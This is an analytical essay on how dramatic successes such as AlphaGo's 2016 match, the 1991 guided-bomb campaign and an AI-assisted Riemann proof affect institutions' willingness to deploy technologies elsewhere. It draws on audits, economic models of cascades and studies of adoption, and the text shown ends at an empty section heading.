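# How a Showcase Success Changes Institutions' Willingness to Deploy a Technology Elsewhere, and What This Predicts for AI

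## What is a showcase success, and what can it change?

A showcase success is a visible, dramatic result that people outside a technology's field treat as proof of what the technology can do. Armies, hospitals and banks often first take a new technology seriously because of such a result, usually from another place and line of work, and then have to decide whether to trust the technology in their own work. Air forces faced that decision after guided bombs drew the world's attention in the 1991 air war against Iraq, and the US military faces it now, after using AI in the 2026 war with Iran.

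One well-documented example is the Go match played in Seoul in March 2016 between AlphaGo, a program built by Google's AI company DeepMind, and Lee Sedol, a top professional. AlphaGo won all but the fourth of the five games, according to the encyclopedia article *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*. *AlphaGo and Beyond* (Kania, 2017) reports that China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) then convened high-level seminars on the match. Its strategists saw a turning point, because a machine that could master the tactics of Go might one day take on an integral role in command decisions. The PLA had traditionally drawn its lessons from other countries' wars, and Kania remarked on how odd it was that this one came from a game. AlphaGo could only play Go, so the match left open whether a related system would be useful to military commanders.

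Institutional appetite is an organisation's willingness to fund, permit and rely on a technology, and it shows in budgets, rules and use. Extension means using the technology for a task or in a setting other than the one in which it succeeded. The stakes of a task are how bad the consequences of an error are and how hard they are to reverse. They are higher in battle, where a bad order can kill people, than in Go, where a bad move can lose a game.

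A brake is a rule, procedure or body that slows, conditions or stops an extension. It can be as modest as a rule for awarding a prize. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude, Anthropic's AI system, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a proof, called the result historic but withheld the prize for the time being. Its rules require mathematicians to understand and broadly accept a proof, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026), so a computer's check of every step is not enough.

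### Three effects that people run together

An institution that uses a technology more after a famous success may be using it more for the same task, as when a mathematician who has read about the Riemann proof gives Claude another conjecture to prove. In this case, the success is direct evidence, and the main risk is that the next problem is harder.

It could also mean use in a new task with similar stakes. The PLA's war-gaming comes close to this. The Jamestown Foundation's *Learning Without Fighting* describes AlphaGo as an inspiration "of sorts" for a new direction in Chinese war-games, in which a more capable AI could play the enemy and make exercises more realistic. If the software plays badly, the officers waste an exercise and, worse, may learn something false, but they have time to discover the error.

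Or the institution may use the technology where errors would do far more harm, for instance in commanding real forces. The worry about showcase successes is that they will encourage this kind of extension, especially before anyone has tested the technology in the new task. The boundary between the two kinds of use is not always sharp. The same Jamestown analysis covers both the war-games and Chinese thinking about AI in future command, and an army could move from war-games to real command in steps that each look small.

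Moving a technology into higher-stakes work is sometimes the right decision, because people make errors there too, and an institution that waits for perfect evidence goes on making them. The decision should depend on whether the reasons for the original success still hold in the new place. *The Role of Demonstrations in Federal R&D Policy* (1978), which four RAND researchers wrote for the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, traces how reproducible a technology is from site to site to three properties: how much the inputs vary, whether they change while the process runs, and how good the theory connecting inputs to results is. A large coal plant burns fuel with predictable characteristics, and engineers understand the process well. A reading programme depends on teachers and pupils, who differ from school to school and change one another as they work. Success at one power station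 is therefore decent evidence about the next, and much stronger than the evidence one classroom provides about another.

People disagree in a similar way about the Riemann proof. The headline of Munchau (2026), *If AI can crack Riemann, it can do your job*, extends the success to any job, although the column concedes that AI has not got rid of radiologists, despite the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that it would. The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, inferred more narrowly that the methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". On that view, the success carries over to tasks with checkable answers, however high the stakes (Yudkowsky's example is improving AI itself), but gives much less reason to trust AI in work where nobody can be certain whether the answer was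 right.

The 1978 study also distinguished between demonstrations that officials run to find out whether an innovation works and those they run to persuade others to adopt one they already believe in. It warned that if nobody specifies the purpose, an agency can end up promoting something that lawmakers still regard as unproven. The study considered a demonstration credible if it ran at or near full scale in a realistic environment. The match in Seoul met that standard as a test of Go, but it was also persuasive about military command, for which it came nowhere near meeting the standard.

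### Four questions to put to each case

Claimed successes often turn out to be smaller than reported once someone checks them. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) gives several examples from mathematics. Of 32 AI solutions to Paul Erdős's problems that the mathematician Terence Tao has tracked, 14 turned out to be in earlier papers. In October 2026 OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 AI-written papers within a day over a sign error, and about 38 of 290 machine-checked files did not state the theorem that the accompanying paper claimed. The Riemann proof has held up. It was written in Lean, a proof-checking language, and the community that maintains Lean verified it. Even so, *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, by De Toffoli and Duede, argues that a proof has to give people insight and that this one gives none. Their objection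 is about what should count as a proof, and it is a useful reminder to specify what a system has succeeded at. For weapons or surgery, the equivalent evidence is an audit done after the excitement has passed, preferably by someone who neither sold nor bought the system.

Spending is the best evidence of whether appetite rose beyond the earlier trend. Within days of Lee Sedol's defeat, the South Korean president, Park Geun-hye, announced an investment of one trillion won (then about $860 million) in AI by 2020. Gizmodo reported that Park said the country was lucky to have had the "AlphaGo shock" before it was too late. The link is about as strong as one finds, because the plan had a budget and a date, and Park herself named the cause. But Gizmodo also reported that the research centre in the plan had reportedly been in preparation already, so the match may have changed only its size or timing.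 We also can't conclude from the investment that South Korea could put AI to work. Analysts in South China Morning Post's *Now it's personal* judged its innovators far behind those of China and the United States.

Official statements without spending behind them are weaker evidence. *Tanács Zoltán* (Ancsy, 2026) reported that Hungary's minister for science and technology had responded to OpenAI's October mathematics results by calling for a rethink of the human role in science and the economy. The minister's post shows little more than that the news had reached a government. What an institution says can even conflict with what it buys. *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026) used a keyword search of the PLA's official newspaper to count articles asserting that human commanders keep final authority over AI-enabled operations. These rose 3.4-fold,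 from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, while articles mentioning AI at all rose 2.6-fold, from 967 to 2,513. But researchers whose work Lim discusses went through thousands of the PLA's procurement requests and found it prototyping AI for targeting and decision support at a pace that they thought should worry Washington. The newspaper alone might suggest that the army was growing more cautious. Since the counts begin two years after AlphaGo's match in Seoul, they cannot show whether the match changed anything.

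We can judge whether the stakes rose by comparing the worst plausible error in the old task with the worst in the new one, and by asking who could undo each. Changes in the rules are good evidence because rules specify who must approve an action and who may stop it. Stakes can also rise while the task stays the same. Software that suggests a target to an officer becomes more dangerous if the officer no longer has time to refuse, because an error that someone would have caught now goes through. Kania found PLA thinkers who expected this time pressure. They argued that keeping a human in the loop could become a liability once fighting runs at machine speed.

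Accident and error records are the best evidence of whether results held up in the new setting, provided they also show how often people used the technology and how the old method performed. No such public record exists for military command by AI, so this question remains open for the PLA. Lim doubts the results would hold up because decision-support software relies on reports about readiness and supplies, and officers who have watched their superiors disappear in purges have a motive to inflate those reports. Go doesn't have this problem because both players see the whole board. Lim considers systems that work mainly from sensor data less vulnerable. A success might therefore carry over to targeting but not to planning, even within one army.

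### Other reasons for faster adoption

If institutions become more willing to deploy a technology after a showcase success, the success may not be the cause. The technology may also have become cheaper. If price explains the change, adoption should rise as the price falls, and institutions that paid no attention to the showcase should be buying as readily as those that did.

The effect of competition is harder to separate from that of a showcase success, because rivals watch each other's successes. According to a Hoover Institution analysis, worry about the apparent superiority of Western AI, as demonstrated by AlphaGo, catalysed China's decision to give AI strong state support "to some extent", and that qualifier is probably warranted. AlphaGo's success mattered partly because a foreign company had achieved it, and a Chinese program with the same record might have caused less alarm in Beijing.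 If fear of a rival drives adoption, purchases should follow the rival's moves, including routine ones that never make the news.

The trend may also have been under way already, as with the Korean research centre. Or officials who wanted the technology all along may use the success as a convenient argument. According to the 1978 study, demonstration projects help a policy's promoters to "get a foot in the door". An official document that cites a famous success therefore doesn't prove that the success led to the decision, because its author may have already made the decision and cited the success to persuade others.

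Historians can sometimes get round this. In *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas studied prizes that the Royal Agricultural Society of England offered at its annual competitions between 1839 and 1939. A prize committee tends to choose fields that are already "hot", so a burst of invention afterwards might have come anyway. For some prizes, however, the society rotated its categories on a strict schedule. The effect on patent quality was especially clear for those prizes, which makes it hard to attribute to fashion. The prizes drew in inventors, so they provide little evidence about the users of a technology. Showcase successes rarely arrive on a schedule, so for most of them the best substitute for this method is a good record of budgets and use from the years before.

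A success can also reduce willingness to deploy a technology, or at least increase calls to limit it. Counting only the institutions that became more willing would miss this effect. After the Riemann proof, technology leaders warned of a loss of human control and called for limits on AI, according to The Korea Daily's *Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

### The showcases nobody remembers

The largest difficulty is selection bias. Showcase successes that led nowhere drop out of the histories, so a list of famous cases makes it seem that such successes lead to further change more regularly than they do.

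An invented example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose that 100 technologies have a showcase success and 20 of them then spread to riskier work. If historians remember 18 of those 20 but only 8 of the other 80, the record contains 26 cases, 18 of which spread. A reader would put the chance of spreading at 69 per cent, when it is 20 per cent. In general, the share in the record is pa / (pa + (1 − p)b), where p is the true share that spread, a is the chance that historians remember a case that spread, and b is the chance that they remember one that did not. This equals p only when a and b are equal.

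Even if we knew the true figure, we would need to compare it with the rate for technologies that had no showcase success. If those also moved into riskier work 20 times in 100, the successes would have made no difference. Disasters probably distort the record further, because accidents lead to inquiries and books, while risky extensions that work become ordinary practice and few people study how they began.

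One remedy is to start from a list of successes or trials, rather than from the famous outcomes, and see what became of them. In *Analysis of Federally Funded Demonstration Projects*, Baer, Johnson and Merrow (1976) looked at 24 US projects intended to promote new technology for commercial use. They concluded that a technology's spread depended on "market pull" and not "technology push", and that demonstrations were weak tools for overcoming institutional barriers.

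The 1978 study describes three projects whose technologies spread to different degrees. One city's staff designed a mechanised refuse truck that cut labour costs and won the approval of more than 90 per cent of the public. No manufacturer had taken part, none could be found to sell the truck, and it spread only piecemeal. At Freeport in Texas, engineers considerably improved a desalination process during its demonstration, but they had to interrupt the plant to do so. Potential buyers took the interruptions as a sign of unreliability and stayed away, trusting the technology too little. After express bus lanes were demonstrated on the Shirley Highway near Washington, other cities with similar commuting corridors adopted them.

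These projects were sponsored and mostly unglamorous, and the researchers studied whether an innovation spread at all, not whether it spread to more dangerous work. They are still the closest thing to a fair sample, and a striking success among them often changed very little elsewhere.

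## Why would one visible success make an institution use a technology elsewhere?

An explanation of why some showcase successes spread must also account for why others don't. Economists, sociologists and scholars of war have each proposed explanations, and more than one can be true of the same institution. An air force might learn from a success, copy neighbouring air forces and give in to its own enthusiasts at the same time. But the explanations predict different behaviour, so researchers with good records can often tell which mattered most.

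### A success as evidence

The simplest explanation is that a success is evidence and institutions learn from it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, gives the amount by which they should change their minds:

odds that it works in the new task, after the success = odds before × (probability of the success if it works in the new task ÷ probability of the success if it doesn't)

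Success at one task can be evidence that a technology will work at another, so an institution can rationally become more willing to use it there before anyone has tested it. Suppose a hospital thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a program can plan treatments, and the program then does very well at reading scans. If 90 per cent of programs that can plan treatments would have done that well, and so would 60 per cent of those that can't, the hospital should raise its estimate to about 27 per cent. If only 10 per cent of those that can't would have done that well, it should raise its estimate to about 69 per cent. The size of the increase therefore depends on how often a program that is useless for planning would have had the same success, which news reports rarely cover. The increase should also be smaller if developers enter many contests and publicise only the one they won, because they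 were then likely to have a success to publicise whether or not the program could plan treatments.

With a 69 per cent chance of success, using the program makes sense only if a failure would do less than about 2.2 times as much harm as a success would do good. A small, reversible trial easily meets that condition, but full use on patients may not. An institution that is learning would therefore usually run a trial first, and its willingness to use the program would rise most for tasks that resemble the original one.

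A technology can have a real success and still lack something users care about. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, cite a New Mexico village with 84 growers, where a hybrid seed corn yielded three times as much as the old seed. The share of growers planting it rose from zero in 1945 to 60 per cent in 1947, then fell to 3 per cent in 1949 because the villagers had decided that it tasted worse. They could easily go back to the old seed the next spring, but an institution can't learn from its mistakes that way when it moves a technology into work where errors are irreversible.

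### Copying other adopters' choices

Bikhchandani and colleagues mainly studied a less reassuring process, the information cascade, in which each actor copies earlier decisions and ignores its own evidence. The group can settle on the wrong choice even though nobody in the model is foolish or values conformity.

In a simple model, institutions A, B, C and so on decide in turn whether to adopt a technology that has a 50% chance of being worth its cost. Each runs a private trial that gives the right answer with probability 0.7. Each also sees the earlier institutions' choices but not their trial results. If an institution's evidence is evenly balanced, it tosses a coin.

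Suppose the technology is in fact worth adopting. A has only its own trial to go on, so it adopts with probability 0.7. B can work out A's result from A's choice. If B's own trial agrees, B does the same as A, and if it disagrees, the evidence is one against one and B tosses the coin. After two decisions there are three possibilities:

- Both adopt, which starts a correct cascade: 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.595
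- Both reject, which starts a wrong cascade: 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.195
- They split, and there is no cascade: 0.21

If A and B have both adopted, C adopts even when its own trial goes badly. A's good result cancels C's bad one, and B's choice is still some evidence in the technology's favour, although B may have decided by tossing a coin. C would put the chance that the technology is worth its cost at about 57 per cent, which is just enough for it to adopt. But because C would have adopted whatever its trial showed, its choice gives D no new information. D and every institution after it are therefore in the same position as C.

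If A and B make opposite choices, C decides as though it were first. The chance that no cascade has begun is multiplied by 0.21 with each further pair, and after ten institutions it is below one in 2,000. Nearly every line therefore ends in a cascade, and about a quarter of the cascades are wrong (0.195 ÷ (0.195 + 0.595)). By symmetry, when the technology is not worth its cost, about a quarter of the lines end with everybody adopting it.

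An institution that relied only on its own trial would be wrong 30 per cent of the time, so the thousandth in the line does little better than the first. If 21 institutions instead pooled their trial results and followed the majority, they would be wrong only about 3 per cent of the time. The evidence also exists in a cascade, but the institutions do not share it.

In the model, actors see only each other's choices, whereas a showcase displays a result to everyone at once. That result helps people judge the original task, but it is only a rough signal about a new task, and everyone receives the same one. Suppose the signal is right 75 per cent of the time, slightly more often than a private trial. A would then follow the showcase even when its own trial disagreed, and so would B and all the others, so no trial would affect any decision. Bikhchandani and colleagues derive the same effect for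 a "fashion leader", an actor with slightly better information who decides first. They also prove that releasing information to the public before anyone has decided can leave some people worse off, because the early choices then reveal less about what the early actors knew.

Once a cascade has begun, further public information only helps. In one model, where private signals are right 75 per cent of the time, the thousandth actor had an 81 per cent chance of being in a correct cascade without public information. The chance rose to 86 per cent if an average of one result had become public along the way, and to 98 per cent with ten. Even when a thousand institutions have adopted a technology, their choices rest on the evidence of the first few, so a cascade should collapse after modest bad news. Adoption that survives several bad reports probably has another cause.

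The real-world evidence for cascades is weaker than the mathematical case for them. Iowa farmers between 1928 and 1941 took nine years on average to adopt hybrid corn after first hearing of it, and the reason they gave most often was that a neighbour had adopted it. This is consistent with a cascade, but it is at least as consistent with ordinary learning, because a farmer can see the neighbour's crop as well as the neighbour's choice. Cascades are more plausible where outsiders can see that an organisation has bought something but not how well it worked, as is often the case with weapons and with software that a company uses internally.

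### Copying the successful organisation

In 1983 the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued that when managers do not understand a technology well, or their own goals are unclear, they copy organisations they regard as more legitimate or successful. This copying makes organisations in the same line of work resemble each other. Managers may do it without believing that the technology will improve results. For example, a hospital that copies a famous hospital's AI strategy looks modern to its funders, whether or not the AI helps patients.

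Concern for their careers can also lead managers to copy one another. As Bikhchandani and colleagues note, the economists David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein showed in 1990 that a manager may copy an earlier manager's action to gain a reputation for ability. If the usual choice fails, a manager can point to everyone else who made it, an excuse that someone who fails alone doesn't have.

Imitation and cascades can look identical from outside, since in both an institution does what others have done. The best way to tell them apart is by how institutions respond to bad news. A cascade rests on only a little information, so a disappointing report can easily end it. Conformity that rests on penalties for standing out, or on a wish to belong, grows stronger as more organisations join and may survive such a report. Another clue is which organisation an institution copies, because an imitator chooses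 the most admired one, while a learner chooses the one whose circumstances are most like its own.

We would also expect imitators to announce more than they use, since the announcement alone brings much of the benefit. That does not fit Lim's report that the Chinese army's procurement of AI went further than cautious official language suggested. A more general weakness is that the theory doesn't depend on a showcase success. Peers might also copy a prestigious organisation's routine purchase that nobody outside its field noticed.

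### Money and the ability to reorganise

These processes will have little effect in an institution that cannot change. Horowitz (2010) argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* that an armed force needs both money and organisational capacity to adopt an innovation. It must be able to buy or build the technology and to change how it recruits, trains and operates. Together these make up its adoption capacity. Rich countries can afford expensive innovations, but their bureaucracies often struggle with ones that require complicated organisational changes, which favours smaller, nimbler rivals.

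A showcase has a limited part in this theory. Armed forces need enough exposure to an innovation to know what it can do, but after that its cost and organisational demands mostly determine how it spreads, according to a review of *The Diffusion of Military Power* in Strategic Studies Quarterly. After the Second World War every navy must have known about aircraft carriers, yet most countries bought submarines and anti-ship missiles to counter them instead of building their own. Many countries that could have built nuclear weapons relied on an alliance with the United States instead. Both technologies impressed nearly everyone, but few countries adopted them. Measuring the effect of carriers by counting new ones would miss the navies that responded by buying submarines.

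Horowitz also tested the theory on terrorist groups, using suicide bombing as an innovation that costs little money but requires major organisational change. He put its "debut" at 1981 and predicted that groups founded earlier, whose habits were already established, would be less likely to adopt it. A statistical analysis of 233 groups supported this prediction. Gilli and Gilli (2015) defended three objections to that analysis in *Authors’ Response to Michael C. Horowitz*.

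One objection was that Horowitz should have measured a group's flexibility by its size, because the management research he drew on stresses that large firms struggle with disruptive innovations. Horowitz replied that his theory drew on a broader literature and gave no reason to expect size to matter. Gilli and Gilli pointed out that he had suggested in a footnote to an earlier article that size might matter.

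Their objection to his measure of age was more damaging. Horowitz subtracted each group's founding year from 2006, so a group that formed in 1983 and lasted a single year counted as 23 years old. The measure showed when a group began, not how long it had had to grow rigid. Of the 41 groups that adopted suicide bombing, 18 formed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They may have adopted the tactic because they were young and flexible, or the attacks and the war that followed may have produced groups that wanted to use it from the start. Horowitz replied that his theory was about the link between a group's founding date and the innovation's debut. His new tests accounted for when groups had stopped operating, but they could not separate the two explanations either.

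The remaining objection was that Horowitz assumed every group had an interest in the new tactic, so he counted every failure to adopt it as an inability to adopt it. Gilli and Gilli added a rough measure of incentive, the number of armoured vehicles per hundred soldiers in the army that each group faced. With this measure included, the effect of organisational flexibility was no longer statistically significant in seven of their nine models. Horowitz objected that suicide bombers mostly attack fixed targets such as police stations, which have little to do with tanks. He has a point, and Gilli and Gilli accept that the measure is imperfect, but the solution is to find a better measure rather than assume that every group had the same motive.

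The dispute does not refute all of adoption-capacity theory, since even Gilli and Gilli think that organisational difficulties have slowed the spread of drone warfare. But it does mean that when an institution ignores a success, we cannot tell from that alone whether it was unable or unwilling to follow. The argument about founding dates also raises the possibility that a showcase has its largest effect by leading people to found new organisations, built around the technology and with no old routines to give up, which studies of existing institutions would miss.

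### Displays made for an audience

Many showcases are staged. On 17 July 1984 Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board, which moved spent nuclear fuel by rail, drove an empty train at 100 miles per hour into one of the steel flasks that carry the fuel. According to ANS Nuclear Cafe's *A look back at 1984 U.K. spent fuel flask test* (2020), the locomotive weighed 140 tons and the flask lost 0.29 of its 100 pounds per square inch of pressure. Millions saw the crash on television. The board's chairman, Sir Walter Marshall, told the cameras that if this did not convince people, "they're not going to be convinced by anything" (Collins and Pinch, *Crash!*, 2002).

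The sociologist Harry Collins wrote in 1988 that events of this kind are displays of virtuosity, not experiments. Even specialists do not know how an experiment will turn out, and they may argue for years over what the result means. In a display, people show an audience something they have already mastered, and they arrange it so that the audience will see only one meaning. The flask demonstration in July fits this description well, because engineers had good reason to expect the flask to survive. They had dropped a full-size one from nine metres that March, and it had behaved as their models predicted.

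A display can still have solid evidence behind it. *Smash Hit! Magnox Lesson for Today* (Tso, Vince and Young, 2007) describes the crash as one part of a four-year programme that cost about £4 million. (Tso worked for Arup, an engineering firm that took part in the programme, but the account includes unflattering results.) Much of the work examined whether a result in one setting would hold in another. Engineers dropped flasks at a half, a quarter and an eighth of full size and found that the damage scaled in line with theory. But when plate structures buckled or tore, small models underestimated the damage to large ones. Another team surveyed 1,535 kilometres of the road and rail routes that the flasks travelled, looking for rock faces, tunnel mouths and high bridges that could make an accident worse. Tso and colleagues remark that people remember this programme less well than the crash.

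A viewer who saw only the crash could not tell whether such a programme existed, and the same film could have accompanied a much weaker case. Collins calls this effect "distance lends enchantment". In Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins*, he explains that the further people are from scientific work, the more decisively perfect, or decisively wrong, it looks to them. Specialists know about the awkward results and the judgement calls. If displays are driving the appetite for a technology, ministers and chief executives should be more confident in it than the engineers who report to them. Distance can also make a technology look worse than it is, as it did when potential buyers misjudged the Freeport desalination plant.

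AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol was both a test and a display. Eckel, Ernst and Schröter (2023), in *Tech*, call it a demonstration "wrapped as a competition". Lee was trying to win, which made the match a far more genuine test than a rehearsed crash. But DeepMind chose the game, and the match shaped what the public thought neural networks could do in areas far removed from Go. According to Eckel and colleagues, proponents of neural networks treated the victory as grounds for calling them the most important technology of the century.

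Armed forces also stage displays to impress rivals. Revealing a secret weapon brings political advantage but gives the other side a chance to prepare against it. Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, found that states are more likely to reveal one when it could be duplicated and when they doubt that the adversary could counter it. Outsiders therefore see a selection of military successes, chosen partly to impress rivals. A military's appearance can also be a poor guide to its strength. An article review from H-Diplo/ISSF, an online forum on international security, describes Soviet warships that looked invincible beside American ones. The American ships looked unimpressive, with their missiles hidden inside the hull, but were better in the ways that matter in a fight.

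### Who has to prove what

Before a success, an institution usually has some people who want the technology, some who distrust it and many who are busy with other work. A famous result can give the advocates more influence even if nobody changes their opinion. They get a budget and staff, ambitious colleagues want to join them, and senior people pay attention to them. A year later the institution has an office whose existence depends on finding more uses for the technology.

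A success without such a group behind it may not spread, as with the mechanised refuse truck that no manufacturer would sell. The group may also exist before the showcase and arrange it, in which case the group's influence explains both the success and the technology's later use elsewhere.

The success can also shift the burden of proof. Doubters may now have to show that the technology won't work in a new task, whereas before the success advocates had to show that it would. If nobody has tested the technology in that task, neither side can prove its case, so the decision goes against whichever side has to. The institution can therefore move from refusal to approval without learning anything about the new task. Marshall tried to shift the burden publicly with his remark after the train crash, which made the doubters look unreasonable and required nothing further from the board.

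The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 is a well-known case, although it followed a run of successes rather than a single showcase. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the booster rockets advised against launching in weather colder than at any earlier launch. Roger Boisjoly, one of them, later testified that they had been expected to prove the launch unsafe, when engineers normally had to prove a launch safe. The shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew, and nobody had flight data at such a low temperature. The engineers could not prove their case, the managers went ahead, and all seven people on board died.

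This change appears in an institution's paperwork when a request to use the technology no longer needs a trial report, or when a refusal starts to need a written justification. It is hardest to bring about where a rule already states who must supply the evidence and what evidence is enough, because people enthusiastic about the technology then have to change the rule before they can change the decision.

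The table lists what to look for in the record of a particular case.

| Mechanism | Observable sign | When it is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Trials precede full use, and appetite rises most for similar tasks | The success was likely whether or not the technology suits the new task |
| Information cascade | Institutions follow earlier adopters against their own trials, then retreat after modest bad news | Adopters publish their results |
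| Imitation | Institutions copy admired organisations and announce more than they use | Managers can easily measure performance |
| Adoption capacity | Institutions that saw the same success respond differently, according to money and ability to reorganise | The technology is cheap and fits existing routines |
| Staged demonstration | Leaders are more confident than their engineers and cite the display, not the tests behind it | Buyers run their own tests |
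| Internal politics | New offices and budgets appear, and doubters have to supply the evidence | A rule fixes in advance who must prove what |

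## What did guided weapons achieve in 1991, and where were they used next?

In January 1991 the United States and its allies began a 43-day air campaign to force Iraq's army out of Kuwait. Millions of television viewers watched film of a bomb dropping down an air shaft of the Iraqi Defence Ministry in Baghdad. The bomb was a guided munition, a bomb or missile that corrects its path towards a target after release. The film made an ideal showcase success because viewers didn't need to know anything about bombing to see that the weapon had worked.

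Many of the guided bombs in that war followed laser light. A crew, often in the aircraft that drops the bomb, points a laser at the target and holds it there. The target scatters some of the light back, a detector in the bomb's nose measures which side the light is coming from, and small fins steer the bomb towards it. The bomb can therefore correct most errors of wind and aim as it falls, which an ordinary bomb cannot do. But the light needs a clear path from the laser to the target and from the target to the bomb. Cloud and smoke scatter and absorb it, so the detector may have nothing to follow. They also obscure the target from the infrared cameras crews use to find it.

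Laser-guided bombs were already a generation old in 1991. Hallion, in *Precision Guided Munitions and the New Era of Warfare*, dates the modern precision era to 13 May 1972, when American fighters used them to bring down the Thanh Hoa bridge in North Vietnam. Dozens of aircraft had been lost attacking the bridge over the previous seven years. Watts (2013), in *The Evolution of Precision Strike*, reports that the US Air Force used nearly 10,500 laser-guided bombs in the 13 months from February 1972, and that about half were direct hits. They made up 4.3 per cent of the munitions used in 1991, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, and StrategyPage's *Warplanes* (2003) puts the total number of bombs at 227,000. These figures imply that roughly 10,000 laser-guided bombs were used in 1991, probably no more than in Vietnam, even though it was the 1991 war that made them famous.

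American planners had also kept working on precision between the two wars. Watts describes a 1975 study for the Pentagon which argued that very accurate conventional weapons could often replace nuclear ones. Watts also describes a late-1970s programme that tested missiles for hitting tanks far behind the front. By 1986 NATO's military committee had endorsed the idea. Any estimate of the 1991 showcase's effect has to allow for this earlier trend.

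### What the auditors found

The General Accounting Office (GAO), the US Congress's audit agency, spent more than three years checking how well the weapons had worked. It published an unclassified summary, *Operation Desert Storm* (1996), and a much fuller version, *Operation Desert Storm* (1997), after the Pentagon agreed to declassify most of the original report.

GAO's auditors combined two sets of wartime records. One was a database of air strikes on 862 targets, compiled by the Gulf War Air Power Survey, a study the Air Force had commissioned under a civilian director. The other was the Defense Intelligence Agency's damage reports, which covered only 357 of those targets. The auditors counted a target as a full success if the agency concluded in its last damage report that the attack had met its objective and no further strike was necessary. They also interviewed more than 100 pilots.

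Guided weapons accounted for 8 per cent of the munitions' tonnage and 84 per cent of their cost. An unguided bomb cost $649 on average and a laser-guided one more than $30,000. Each target that GAO counted as a full success received, on average, more than 11 tons of guided munitions and 44 tons of unguided ones.

The 11 tons reflect the whole process of finding a target, hitting it and checking the result, not just aim. Commanders often did not know whether an attack had worked, so they sent more aircraft to the same place, and GAO counted all the bombs that fell before the last damage report. Most targets received both guided and unguided weapons, so the figure also doesn't show which kind did the damage. Targets that were attacked less successfully had received slightly less guided tonnage (about 9 tons) and more unguided (about 54). This is mild evidence in favour of guidance, but the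 pattern did not hold across all 12 categories of target.

GAO's checks of particular claims were more damaging. The company that made the most advanced laser guidance kit advertised "one target, one bomb", and Pentagon officials took up the phrase. GAO sampled 20 targets attacked with these bombs and found that each had received at least two, with an average of four and a maximum of ten. Manufacturers had described several aircraft as able to find targets in any weather or in poor visibility, but pilots said that cloud, smoke and even high humidity seriously degraded their sensors. Some pilots could not tell a tank from a truck. GAO concluded that many official and commercial claims were overstated, misleading, inconsistent with the best data or impossible to verify.

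The Pentagon and GAO disagreed about the accuracy of the F-117, a "stealth" aircraft designed to be hard for radar to detect, partly because they counted different things. The Pentagon reported that 80 per cent of the bombs the F-117 dropped had hit their targets. GAO put the chance that a planned strike would hit at between 41 and 60 per cent. A scheduled F-117 mission had only a 75 per cent chance of releasing its bombs, partly because of the weather, and multiplying this by the 80 per cent hit rate gives GAO's upper figure of 60 per cent. Excluding the third or so of reported hits that lacked support or conflicted with other data lowers the result to about 40 per cent, close to GAO's lower figure. An engineer might reasonably care about the Pentagon's rate, but a commander deciding how many aircraft to send needs GAO's, because some planned missions never release their bombs.

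GAO still described the F-117's hit rate as highly effective, and the air campaign as part of perhaps the most successful American war of the century. The success was real, but it was smaller than the publicity suggested and conditions were favourable. The allies had six months to prepare, the ground was flat and bare, and Iraq made little attempt at jamming. The Gulf War Air Power Survey's *Operations and Effects and Effectiveness* (1993) describes one of the region's longest recent spells of bad weather, but the weather in other places would usually be worse. GAO reported that, on average, the cloud base is at or below 3,000 feet for 9 per cent of the time over Baghdad, 33 per cent at Osan in South Korea and 64 per cent at St Petersburg. A planner applying the lesson of 1991 to Korea would have had to allow for more low cloud.

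### The Air Force's reply

*GAO Launches a Dud* (1996) gave the Air Force's side in Air & Space Forces Magazine, which belongs to an association that supports the service. It quoted Paul Kaminski, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, who objected that GAO had averaged together every strike between two damage reports. An F-117 that hit a heavily defended target on the first night therefore got no more credit than an aircraft that bombed the same place later, when it was safer. Commanders had also given guided weapons the most difficult targets. F-117s flew 2 per cent of combat sorties but attacked more than 40 per cent of the strategic targets.

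Those are good objections to ranking one aircraft against another, and GAO admitted that its data could not separate the effects of different weapons. The magazine's numerical comparison is weaker. It compares an average of 2.2 guided munitions per target destroyed in 1991 with 9,000 bombs in the Second World War and 176 in Vietnam. Hallion's table gives nearly the same figures for the two earlier wars, but as the number of unguided bombs needed for a 90 per cent chance of hitting a target of 60 by 100 feet. The Vietnam figure therefore leaves out the laser-guided bombs used in 1972.

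Comparing two weapons from the same war is fairer. *Air Power Promises and Modernization Trends after Operation Desert Storm* (Bloomgarden and Conetta, 1994) put the requirement in 1991 at 30 unguided bombs and eight flights for a target that one laser-guided bomb could hit in a single flight. At GAO's average prices, the 30 bombs would cost about $19,500, less than the guided one, but seven more crews would have to fly over enemy defences. By that standard, guided bombs were well worth having, even if each target needed two or four.

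The Pentagon also told GAO that better weapons, such as satellite-guided bombs, would fix the problems. A satellite-guided bomb is an ordinary bomb with a new tail containing a satellite-navigation receiver and motion sensors. The crew enters the target's coordinates, and the tail steers the bomb there even when nobody can see the ground. GAO replied that only rigorous testing under realistic conditions could establish how well the new weapons worked. Independent testing later held back other programmes too.

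The Air Force turned out to be largely right about the weather. American forces dropped 6,542 satellite-guided bombs in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), weather made only 4 per cent of sorties impossible or ineffective, and most of the weather cancellations fell within three days. But Government Executive's *Air Force assesses impact of Iraq campaign* (2003) reported that the Air Force had not assessed how accurate any of the bombs were. The satellite-guided bombs also depended on correct coordinates and on a signal that an enemy might jam.

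### How far the appetite grew

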